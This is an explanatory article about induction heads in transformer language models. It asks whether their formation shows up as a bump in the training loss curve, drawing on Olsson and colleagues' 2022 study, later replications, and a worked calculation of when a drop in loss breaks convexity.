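# When the formation of induction heads shows in a language model's training loss curve

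## Training loss, induction heads and the phase change

Induction heads are small components that transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, develop early in training. They continue patterns that have already occurred in a text. For example, once a name has appeared, they make the model more likely to complete it the same way the next time. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported that these components form abruptly, and that a small bump appears at the same time in the training loss curve, the plot engineers use to follow a training run.

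### Next-token prediction and its loss

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models in the 2022 study had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. At every position in a text, the model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to each token in the vocabulary. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text.

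The cross-entropy loss at one position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 65,536 tokens has a loss of about 11.1 nats at every position. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is one half and zero when p is 1. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so if the loss on a token drops by 0.1 nats, its probability has grown by a factor of about 1.1, and a drop of 1 nat means a factor of about 2.7.

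The per-token loss is the loss on a single token in a specific context. The aggregate loss is the average per-token loss over a batch or test set.

At each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes the average loss across all positions, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower that average. It also logs the average. The training loss curve plots these logged averages against the number of steps or tokens processed so far. The small models in the 2022 study processed about 10 billion tokens in 10,000 steps, so each point on such a curve would average the loss over about a million predictions.

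Training batches vary in difficulty, which is enough to make the logged loss curve jitter. One remedy is to save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and test them all on the same text. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, one every 50 steps, and ran them all on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens. Their published loss curves show the average loss over one token from each passage. These curves are therefore steadier than the one a training program logs, so the same bump may be harder to see in an ordinary log.

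Loss normally falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so the loss curve is convex. The bump is a short period when the loss falls faster than it did just before, which breaks the convexity, though the loss need not rise as the name suggests.

### Layers and attention heads

A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to them, so after any given layer, the vector at a position equals the original token's vector plus everything the components so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that reverse-engineers neural networks, describes this running total as a shared channel called the residual stream.

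Those components are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and attention heads. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information from one position to another, using a query, a key and a value vector that they compute at every position. To update the current position, a head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at each position up to and including the current one, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight.

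A layer contains several heads (12 in the small models of the 2022 study). They all receive the same input, so no head can use the output of another head in its own layer, though heads in later layers can.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains "The Dursleys" twice. The tokenizer of the 2022 models split the phrase into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Once the model has processed the second occurrence as far as "urs", two heads in different layers work together to predict the next token.

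1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one just before it and copies across which token stood there. At the first "leys", the residual stream now holds the information that the preceding token was "urs".
2. In a later layer, the *induction head* computes a query from the current token, the second "urs". Its keys come from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head wrote to, so a key matches the query wherever the *preceding* token was "urs". The first "leys" is such a position, and the induction head attends to it.
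3. The value at that position carries the identity of the token itself, "leys". The induction head writes this to the current position in a form that raises the model's score for "leys" as the next token.

If the probability of "leys" goes from 0.1 to 0.8 as a result (invented figures), the per-token loss there falls by about 2.1 nats.

After a sequence A B … A, the circuit raises the probability of B. The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it also works for names not seen in training and for strings of random tokens, where a stored table of common word pairs would not help. The rule can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss on "Potter" went up when induction heads formed, because the model now predicted the "D" of "Dursley".

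Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested this two-step account on two-layer models without MLPs, in a comment that appeared alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and compared the damage with that of removing the head. Exact previous-token attention in the first head recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to the first token of the text and to exact matches of A recovered about 65%, and also allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The previous-token step is thus close to exact in these models, while the induction head does somewhat more than match single tokens. Models can also build the circuit in more than one way. In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a version in which the first head copies the *position* of the earlier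 "urs" and the second head moves one place forward from it.

### Why one layer is normally not enough

Both versions need a head that uses another head's output. The attention score between two positions depends only on the residual stream at those two positions. In the first layer, the stream at "leys" contains "leys" but nothing about the token before it, so no key there can match a query for a token that follows "urs".

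Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved the limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their task is to output, for each token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. A one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of width m and p bits of numerical precision can solve the task on inputs of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, constant width and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

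The proof uses a game from communication theory. Alice holds a string of k bits and Bob holds an index. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at his index. No message shorter than k bits can guarantee success. To turn the game into an induction task, Bob puts a marker before each of Alice's bits, using a question mark for the bit at his index and a zero for the others, and adds another question mark at the end of the sequence. By the induction rule, the next symbol should be the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the final position is a ratio of two sums, and every term in those sums depends on Alice's bits alone or on symbols Bob knows. Alice could therefore send the partial sums for her bits, which take about hmp bits over all heads, and Bob could finish the calculation. If hmp were much smaller than k, a transformer that solved the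 task would let them win the game with a message shorter than k bits, which is impossible.

The theorem describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with input length, but it doesn't rule out one-layer models at everyday lengths. Twelve heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers give a product of about 147,000, well above the 8,192 tokens that fit into the context of the 2022 models. So the bound alone does not explain why the one-layer versions of those models never formed induction heads. The information missing from the keys is the more direct explanation. It fits an experiment by Bietti and others, cited by Sanford and colleagues, in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on a task of this kind and two-layer ones were not.

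Olsson and colleagues built models with a "smeared key", in which each head mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before it, in a proportion learned during training. This performs the function of a previous-token head within a single layer, and one-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to represent induction heads that match on any number of preceding tokens.

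### Two scores

Researchers follow induction heads through training with one measure of the model's behaviour and one of its internals.

The behavioural one concerns in-context learning. The phrase often refers to a model picking up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but Olsson and colleagues use it more broadly to mean that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start. Their *in-context learning score* is the difference between the average loss on the 50th token of a context and the average loss on the 500th. They subtract in one order in their definition and in the other when they report results, so the sign flips. Here the score is the 50th-token loss minus the 500th-token loss, so a larger number means more gain from context. A score of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500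 as at position 50.

The choice of the two positions is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, though other choices gave similar results. A more serious limitation is that the score, being a difference, doesn't change when a model improves by the same amount at both positions. Models from two layers up to 13 billion parameters ended with nearly the same score, although the large ones predicted better at every position. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, before the earlier of the two positions.

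The internal measure is the *prefix-matching score*, computed separately for each head. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times. They measured the average share of a head's attention that went to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, then averaged the result over ten such sequences. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on familiar phrases.

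The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. An induction head must also copy, meaning that it raises the probability of the token it attends to, and a second test scores copying from −1 to 1. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that helped with translation between English, French and German scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. The largest models also had a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, and these are not induction heads. A rising prefix-matching score is good evidence that an induction head is forming, but the copying score is worth checking too.

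### The phase change

In the models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stayed below 0.15 nats at first, climbed to about 0.4 within a short stretch of training, and then hardly changed. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same stretch. Olsson and colleagues call this stretch the *phase change*, by analogy with melting ice. They put it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, and at about 1 to 3 billion in their small models. They set its boundaries by how fast the in-context learning score was changing, not by the bump in the loss that they found within it.

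The term "phase change" describes several things happening at once, and doesn't specify how much of the improvement is due to induction heads. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, which is strong evidence that they cause it. The study did not remove induction heads from the largest models, so the evidence there is mainly that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves.

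It is surprising that the formation of induction heads shows up in the loss curve, since most internal changes do not. The loss is an average over everything the model predicts, so an improvement of 2 nats on one token in ten thousand would lower it by only 0.0002 nats. Olsson and colleagues remark that many behaviours people care about, such as the emergence of arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve". Barez and colleagues make the more general claim that most transitions are too small to detect in the aggregate loss, and that a smooth curve is no evidence that none took place.

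## The bump in the loss curve: the original observation

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, first noticed the bump in a two-layer model. He looked for the tokens whose loss changed most during the bump, which led to the connection with in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues, including Olah, then studied the bump in 34 models. Their paper is the source of the claim that induction heads produce a visible bump in the loss curve, and later work, such as the survey by Barez and colleagues, repeats it.

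### The models and their checkpoints

The team trained twelve small models with one to six layers. Half had only attention heads, and the other half also had MLPs. The training text was a mixture of filtered web pages, internet books and some smaller sources, with about 10% Python code. The team also trained a set of small models on internet books alone, and a few one- and two-layer models to test the smeared keys described below.

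Anthropic also used the six full-scale models for other projects. They had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and were trained on an improved version of the same data mixture.

The team could follow the small models' training much more closely than the full-scale models'. The small models' 200 checkpoints are evenly spaced, about 50 million tokens apart. The full-scale models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints, at step numbers that double each time from 32 to 131,072, plus one or two at the end. Olsson and colleagues note that this makes it harder to judge the shape of the large models' curves.

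By the reported figures, a full-scale model processed about a million tokens per step at first, so its checkpoints fell at roughly 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. The two largest models switched to bigger steps after 2.1 billion tokens, so their later checkpoints fell at higher token counts. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a small model has about 50 checkpoints, while a full-scale model has at most one.

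### What the curves show

The in-context learning score changes most clearly, jumping from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final amount of in-context learning forms during this jump. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it kept improving further into the text.

The loss curve gets steeper in the same window. Olsson and colleagues write that this is the only place in training where the loss is not convex. On a convex loss curve, the drops over equal stretches of training never get larger, so successive drops of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.06 nats (invented figures) would break convexity. The team plots the bump but doesn't report its size in nats or a statistical test for it.

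"The only place" is too strong if taken literally, because the small models' curves also have a slight kink where weight decay, a training setting, changed, and one six-layer model has a loss spike. It would be more careful to say that the bump is the only departure from convexity that the multi-layer models share and that no known change in the training settings explains.

The one-layer model's loss curve has no bump. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models also appear to first separate from the one-layer curve at the phase change. This suggests that extra layers did little to lower the average loss before then.

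The comparison is fairly clean because all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. If an unusual run of text had caused the bump, the one-layer model would probably have shown some sign of it too. But besides induction heads, a one-layer model also lacks any other mechanism that needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues call the comparison "pretty weak evidence by itself", and they raise the possibility that the phase change is when a model learns to combine its layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that change.

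They suggest that the missing heads could explain an earlier finding by Kaplan and others that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones. Scaling laws are formulas that predict loss from model size, data and computation.

Olsson and colleagues found another sign of the phase change by treating a model's losses on 10,000 fixed tokens as a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. They used principal component analysis to project the point's path during training onto the two directions in which the models varied most. The paths of the multi-layer models turn abruptly during the phase change, but the path of the one-layer model does not. So the multi-layer models start to improve on different tokens, as well as improving faster. This fits the changes they saw on individual tokens in a Harry Potter passage, most of which involved repeated text.

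The paper also compares the slopes of the loss curves across model sizes, using the derivative of the loss with respect to the logarithm of tokens processed. This is roughly how much the loss falls each time the amount of training grows by a fixed percentage. The ranking of the models by slope flips at the phase change. The direction of the flip is unclear because the paper first states that small models improve more slowly than large ones before the phase change and faster after it, but then describes faster early learning by small models as unsurprising. The paper lists the flip among its unexplained observations, and it is hard to draw conclusions from it.

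### Checks on the cause

A loss curve can bend because the engineers changed a setting partway through training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Olsson and colleagues report that the phase change does not appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) or weight decay.

According to the technical notes, the warm-up in the small models lasted until 1.5 billion tokens, which is within the range given for their phase change. The warm-up still seems an unlikely cause of the bump, since the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no bump. Repeated training data is not the cause either, because no model saw the same data twice.

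The small models trained only on books went through the phase change in the same way, so it doesn't depend on the particular mixture of web pages, books and code. This evidence comes from only two datasets, however.

The most informative check is the smeared-key experiment, because it changes when induction heads can form. Each head blends the key at position *j* with the one before it:

k̃ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

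Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position *j*, α is a number each head learns during training, and σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 1, the head works as usual. When it is close to 0, the key at "leys" in "The Dursleys" describes "urs", which is what an induction head needs to find.

If induction heads drive the phase change, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper models with smeared keys might do so earlier. If the heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the first prediction. The one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model did so earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. The bump in the loss curve shifted along with the formation of the heads and the change in the in-context learning score.

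This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, since the smeared-key models had the same training as their ordinary counterparts. If the data or the schedule had caused the bump, its timing would not have changed. The experiment is small, though. Olsson and colleagues write in one place that the change comes earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but they present smeared-key models with only one and two layers. They rate this line of evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, and conclude that induction heads are the *minimal* mechanism for the improvement, so other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models.

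A further test connects the heads to the change in loss. For each small model, the team recorded how the loss on each of the 10,000 fixed tokens changed from the start to the end of the phase change. They then removed attention heads one at a time and recorded how the losses changed. They held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, so that each removal affected only the information passed on. Removing an induction head tended to push the losses in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the phase change. Since the published loss curve is the average over these same tokens, this is direct evidence that induction heads contribute to the fall in loss in the small models.

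The six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to removing induction heads. Olsson and colleagues could not explain this.

The main weakness of the design is that each model was trained only once. The models all saw the examples in the same order, which makes comparisons between them cleaner but means they are not independent repetitions. The study therefore cannot show how much the timing or size of the bump would vary with a different random initialization or a different order of text.

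### Two token ranges in one paper

The main text of Olsson and colleagues' paper puts the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and the technical notes give a separate figure for the small models. The PDF gives this figure as "1-3 billion tokens". The web version has "13 billion tokens", which cannot be right because the small models trained on only about 10 billion. It is almost certainly missing a dash. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) also cites the range as 1 to 3 billion.

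The two ranges still overlap only between 2.5 and 3 billion tokens, and the paper does not reconcile them. For the small models, the lower range fits better with the rest of the technical notes. They place the change in weight decay, at about 5 billion tokens, well beyond the phase change, which would make little sense if the phase change lasted until then.

Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing of the phase change depends on batch size and context length, and not detectably on model size, so size probably doesn't explain why the change appears later in the full-scale models. The small and full-scale models also had the same context length and, early in training, about the same number of tokens per step. The coarse checkpoints are a more likely reason for at least part of the difference in timing. If the heads in a full-scale model formed between 1.5 and 3 billion tokens, the first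 checkpoint to show the finished change would be the one at 4.3 billion.

### Small models and large models

The evidence for a visible bump is good in the small models. The checkpoints are dense enough to show the shape of the curve, the one-layer model has no bump, and the bump moves when smeared keys make induction heads easier to form. The evidence doesn't include repeated runs or a measurement of the bump's size.

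The evidence is much weaker in the full-scale models, because one checkpoint inside the window cannot show a brief period of faster improvement. Olsson and colleagues nonetheless describe the results there as roughly the same, and they claim in their introduction that the bump is visible in models of every size with more than one layer. They do note that with only 15 points, it is less surprising that several changes happen at the same time.

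The large models' curves are harder to interpret because most are plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each doubling of training takes up the same width. Suppose the loss falls by 0.20 nats between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens and by 0.30 nats between 2.1 and 4.3 billion (invented figures). The curve looks steeper in the second interval, although the loss fell more slowly per token, because that interval is about twice as long. The loss would have fallen faster per token only if the second drop were more than about twice the first. A bend on such a plot is therefore not equivalent to the loss of convexity in the small models' curves.

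The data from the full-scale models indicate that induction heads appear and in-context learning jumps early in training, between two neighbouring checkpoints. The idea that the aggregate loss has a bump at that moment is mostly an extrapolation from the small models.

### Later studies and public models

Other researchers have confirmed many times that induction heads form, but the bump has received much less attention. Two early examples are comments published with the original paper. Adam Scherlis reported induction heads in two-layer models, and Tom Lieberum found likely ones in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Neither comment mentions a bump in the loss.

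The closest repetition comes from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed next, followed by induction heads, and in-context learning improved as the induction heads appeared. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages, which partly makes up for the single runs in the 2022 study. However, they set the stage boundaries using a measure of how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss, so the stages support the sequence of events but don't test whether the loss curve has a bump.

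Studies of larger models mostly concern timing. Tigges, Hanna and Yu (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens. Abilities and the components behind them emerged at similar token counts across model sizes. Aoyama and colleagues found the same for induction heads in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia, a public model family with many checkpoints. They repeated six of their training configurations with three random seeds each, and the heads formed at nearly the same point every time.

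Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked at three public models with about a billion active parameters. Induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 10 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. The heads may have formed earlier, because the previous checkpoints Xu tested were at 1.1 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 billion for OLMo, and OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion. The figures are therefore compatible with the window in the 2022 paper but do not confirm it.

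Xu also found that the set of induction heads changes later in training. In each model, only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had almost entirely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. This supports Olsson and colleagues' caution that a steady in-context learning score after the phase change doesn't mean the mechanism behind it stays the same.

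These larger studies track heads and abilities, so they provide little evidence about the shape of the aggregate loss. Looking for the bump in a public model would require closely spaced checkpoints from the first few billion tokens, which few models have. Even Pythia's standard checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart from step 1,000 onwards. A retrained version of one small Pythia model, *pythia 160m seed42 dense*, has checkpoints every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000, or about every 100 million tokens. Its makers wanted to study a different transition, but the spacing is close to that of the small models in the 2022 study and should be fine enough to look for the bump.

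## How one circuit can bend an average over all tokens

Induction heads help mainly where a text repeats itself, so most predictions in a batch should change little when the heads form. The average loss curve can still bend if the total improvement is large enough and happens quickly compared with the slow progress before it.

### Share of tokens times nats gained

The aggregate loss is a weighted sum of per-token losses. If a test set has N tokens, and ℓᵢ(t) is the loss on token i after t tokens of training, then

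L(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(t)

Each token has a weight of 1/N, so a kind of token that makes up a share f of the text has a weight of f. Suppose that during the phase change a share f₊ of the tokens improves by g₊ nats on average, a share f₋ gets worse by g₋ nats, and the rest stay the same. The aggregate loss then falls by

h = f₊g₊ − f₋g₋

If the loss falls by 1.5 nats on 8% of tokens, rises by 1 nat on 2%, and stays the same on the rest (invented figures), the average loss falls by 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 nats.

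In the Harry Potter passage that Olsson and colleagues examined, the model gets better at predicting the last token of a repeated "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter".

Training lowers the average loss, so it will strengthen a circuit that makes some predictions worse as long as the gains elsewhere are larger. Copying tends to help in ordinary text because names and phrases often recur. The passage is only an anecdote, as the team points out, and it doesn't show how large the gains and losses are across the training data.

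### How large the drop might be

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect by comparing transformers with language models that use convolutions instead of attention. A plain convolution combines earlier tokens using weights that do not depend on the text, which makes it hard to look up what followed an earlier "urs".

The team singled out tokens that complete a pair already present in the same context. They counted only pairs that occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorized more common ones. These are the tokens an induction head should help predict, and they made up 6.4% of the Pile.

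After 10 billion tokens of training, a transformer with 125 million parameters had a loss of 0.77 nats on repeated pairs, while a convolutional model of about the same size had a loss of 3.24. On all other tokens, the losses were 2.52 and 2.80. Repeated pairs made up 6.4% of tokens, so they contributed 0.064 × 2.47, or about 0.16 nats, to the overall gap of 0.43 nats. The transformer beat Hyena, a stronger convolutional design, by 0.84 nats on repeated pairs. This lowered its average loss by only about 0.05 nats relative to Hyena's, but accounted for the entire overall gap between them.

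These figures compare finished models, not one transformer before and after its phase change. The convolutional models can also do some copying, which shrinks the gap. The count also leaves out common pairs and looser matches, such as a synonym of an earlier word, where induction heads may help too. Still, 0.05 to 0.16 nats seems a reasonable guess at what literal copying adds.

The in-context learning score can't replace this estimate because it measures the difference in loss between two positions, while the aggregate loss averages over all of them. The score rose by about 0.25 nats in the phase change. If the loss fell by 0.05 nats at position 50 and by 0.30 nats at position 500 (invented figures), the score would rise by 0.25 nats, but the aggregate loss of a 512-token passage would probably fall by an amount between 0.05 and 0.30 nats.

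Text length also matters, because later positions have more earlier text to copy from. The models in the 2022 study could take in 8,192 tokens, but the published curves come from 512-token passages, so the drop in the training log may have been larger than the one in those curves.

### Why the improvement comes all at once

A drop of 0.1 nats spread over all of training would be impossible to distinguish from the general decline. Induction heads produce a quicker drop because the parts of the circuit are of little use separately. The induction head needs the previous-token head to supply the information its query matches against, and no other later component uses that information in this way.

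Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. If the other parts of a circuit are missing, improving one part barely alters the loss, so that part develops slowly.

A small model makes the effect easier to see. Let u, v and w measure how complete three parts of a circuit are, from 0 to 1, and suppose the circuit works only as well as their product. Take the loss to be ½(1 − uvw)². Gradient descent then changes u at the rate

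du/dt = vw(1 − uvw)

If v and w are already 1, the rate is 1 − u, so u grows fastest at the start and the loss falls along a smooth exponential curve with no plateau. If all three parts start at 0.1, u begins about 90 times more slowly, because vw is only 0.01. The parts then speed each other up. They take about 6.7 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.3, which removes 5% of the loss, and then about 2.8 units to grow from 0.3 to 0.9, which removes another 88%.

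In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a version of this model with vectors in place of the three numbers, then tested whether a real induction circuit behaves the same way. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a synthetic task. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image from the same class as one of them. The transformer must give the matching label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so it has to read the answer from the context.

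At first the model learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The loss stayed there for a while and then dropped to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

To find out which parts caused the plateau, the team *clamped* some of the model's internal computations, fixing them at their ideal values from the start of training so that the model had to learn only the rest. They worked with a single induction head, for which the drop in loss normally took about 200,000 iterations.

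- With only the first-layer head's attention to the previous token fixed, the loss curve kept a similar plateau and drop.
- With the whole first-layer computation fixed, the drop remained but took about 75,000 iterations.
- With copying fixed, a short plateau and a quick drop of about 50,000 iterations remained.
- With the first layer and copying both fixed, so that only matching was left to learn, the curve was close to exponential.
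- With the first layer and matching both fixed, so that only copying was left, the curve was smoothly exponential.

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden drop in loss. One attends to the previous token and passes its identity forward, one matches the query to the right key, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier work mostly focused on how the model finds the right token to attend to, and treated copying as easy.

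This is stronger evidence than watching the parts develop side by side, because the team changed what the model had to learn and the shape of the loss curve changed too. A second experiment fits the same account. More image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full model's loss.

The task is much simpler than language, though. The query label is the only thing the model has to predict from context, so the share of affected predictions is 1 and the average loss drops sharply. In ordinary text the share may be several percent, so a similar drop on those predictions makes only a small bend in the average.

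### What happens on the plateau

Two theoretical studies explain how the parts of an induction head start to form when each depends on the others. In one of them, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a similar task with n pairs of items and labels. They reduced the induction head to three trainable numbers and proved that these always pass one half in the same order. The number for the output step does so first, after a time proportional to n. The number for matching is next and the one for previous-token attention is last, both after a time proportional to n². The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the inputs are perfectly distinct.

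The output step can develop first because even untrained attention retrieves an average of everything in the context. This average includes the right label, so passing it to the output already helps a little. Matching can then improve on the average, but only slowly, because the untrained first layer carries a very weak signal about which item came before which label. Once the output step and matching are in place, better previous-token attention helps immediately, so this last part develops quickly.

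Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied sequences in which each state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the previous state. Near the plateau, they could describe the model mostly by two numbers, the strength of matching (β) and the strength of previous-token attention (δ). A rough calculation suggests that the loss depends on them only through their product. The loss would then be flat in both directions at the starting point, and the model could stay there for a long time.

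A more careful calculation finds two small additional terms:

L ≈ L₀ − c_β β − c_δ δ

Both coefficients are positive, so the loss surface slopes down slightly towards the induction head. This slope comes from weak regularities in the data. For instance, a sequence is a little more likely than chance to return to its state from two steps earlier. Both numbers therefore grow slowly but steadily. Once they are no longer small, the softmax turns moderate differences in attention scores into nearly exclusive attention, and the loss drops sharply.

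Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by removing the short-range regularity from the data, which should leave previous-token attention to grow only through its link with matching. It then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as they had predicted. So in this setting the model leaves the plateau through steady drift rather than a chance fluctuation.

Other work supports the idea that a model can make progress while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Its attention moved towards the right positions while the loss was barely falling. When they started a new model with the trained attention weights and embeddings, the plateau disappeared. Starting it with the trained MLP did not remove the plateau. This result also suggests that attention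 patterns are the slow part to learn, although the task isn't an induction task.

The order seems to be partly different in real text. In both theories, previous-token attention lags behind matching, but in the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the previous-token heads formed first. This is probably because information about the previous token also helps the model predict common phrases of three or four tokens, which makes these heads useful before any induction head exists. The model was learning such phrases between steps 900 and 6,500. In the same period, the heads that would later form the circuit began to write to and read from the same parts of the residual stream, before the circuit had any measurable effect on attention patterns or outputs.

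Evidence suggests that the sudden drop in loss is not caused by a sudden supply of helpful training text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found that these examples were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from earlier or later stages worked when the researchers moved them into the 100 steps in which the heads were emerging. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in those steps.

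### When a drop breaks convexity

How large and how quick does a drop have to be before it shows? A simple model of the loss curve gives an answer. Suppose that without the phase change the loss would follow a power law,

B(t) = A t^(−a)

where B is the loss above the floor that it approaches after very long training. Now add a drop of total height h in the shape of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, with x = ln t as the horizontal axis:

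L = floor + B − h S((x − x₀)/s), with S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The drop is half complete at x₀, and s sets its width. A curve is convex where its second derivative is positive. On the logarithmic axis, the background contributes a²B to the second derivative. The drop subtracts at most h/(6√3 s²), or about 0.096 h/s², and it does so when it is about 21% complete. The curve therefore stops being convex if

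0.096 h/s² > a²B

How sharply a drop bends the loss curve is proportional to the drop's height divided by the square of its duration. A drop that happens twice as fast therefore needs only a quarter of the height to produce an equally sharp bend.

Suppose a = 0.3, B = 2 nats, and the drop goes from 10% to 90% complete while the number of training tokens doubles. These values are illustrative, not measured, but a width of one doubling is plausible because Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the prefix-matching scores in Hoogland and colleagues' model rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

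A sigmoid of width s goes from 10% to 90% over 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39 widths, so s = 0.693/4.39 ≈ 0.158. The background term is 0.09 × 2 = 0.18, so the threshold is 0.18 × 0.158²/0.096 ≈ 0.05 nats.

The answer changes if the horizontal axis shows tokens on an ordinary linear scale. The background is more strongly curved there, and the condition becomes

h × max[S″/s² − S′/s] > a(a + 1)B

where S′ and S″ are the first and second derivatives of the sigmoid, and the maximum is over the course of the drop. The right-hand side rises from 0.18 to 0.78, while the bracket reaches about 2.86 with s = 0.158. The threshold is now about 0.27 nats, nearly six times as high. A drop of 0.1 nats would thus break convexity on a logarithmic plot but not on a linear plot of the same data.

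The table gives the smallest drop that breaks convexity for three widths, with a and B as before.

| Growth in tokens while the drop goes from 10% to 90% | s | Logarithmic axis | Linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.079 | 0.012 nats | 0.06 nats |
| 2 times | 0.158 | 0.05 nats | 0.27 nats |
| 3 times | 0.25 | 0.12 nats | 0.84 nats |

The last row is relevant to the small models of the 2022 study, whose phase change ran from about 1 to 3 billion tokens. A drop spread over that whole window would have needed to be 0.84 nats to break convexity on a linear axis, far more than copying is likely to contribute. The 0.16 nats from the comparison by Arora and colleagues would be enough if the drop went from 10% to 90% complete while tokens grew by a factor of about 1.7. So if the inputs are roughly right, most of the drop probably happened in part of the window, though the background may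 instead have been flatter than the example assumes.

The threshold also depends on when the transition happens, because B shrinks during training. In the three models that Xu followed, the induction circuits reached their final size after about 6 to 23 billion tokens. If all three models had followed the same background curve with a = 0.3, B would have been about 30% lower at 20 billion tokens than at 6 billion, so a drop about 30% smaller would have met the threshold. This is not a prediction about those models, because they did not all have the same training data, and different datasets have different loss curves.

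Most skills are too rare to come near these thresholds. In the earlier example, a skill that helps on one token in 10,000 lowers the average loss by 0.0002 nats. If that drop is spread over one doubling of the number of tokens, it is over 200 times too small to break convexity on the logarithmic axis and over 1,300 times too small on the linear one. A faster drop could break it, but on the logarithmic axis the drop would have to go from 10% to 90% complete while the number of tokens grew by less than 5%. Even then, the dent would show only on a curve with almost no noise.

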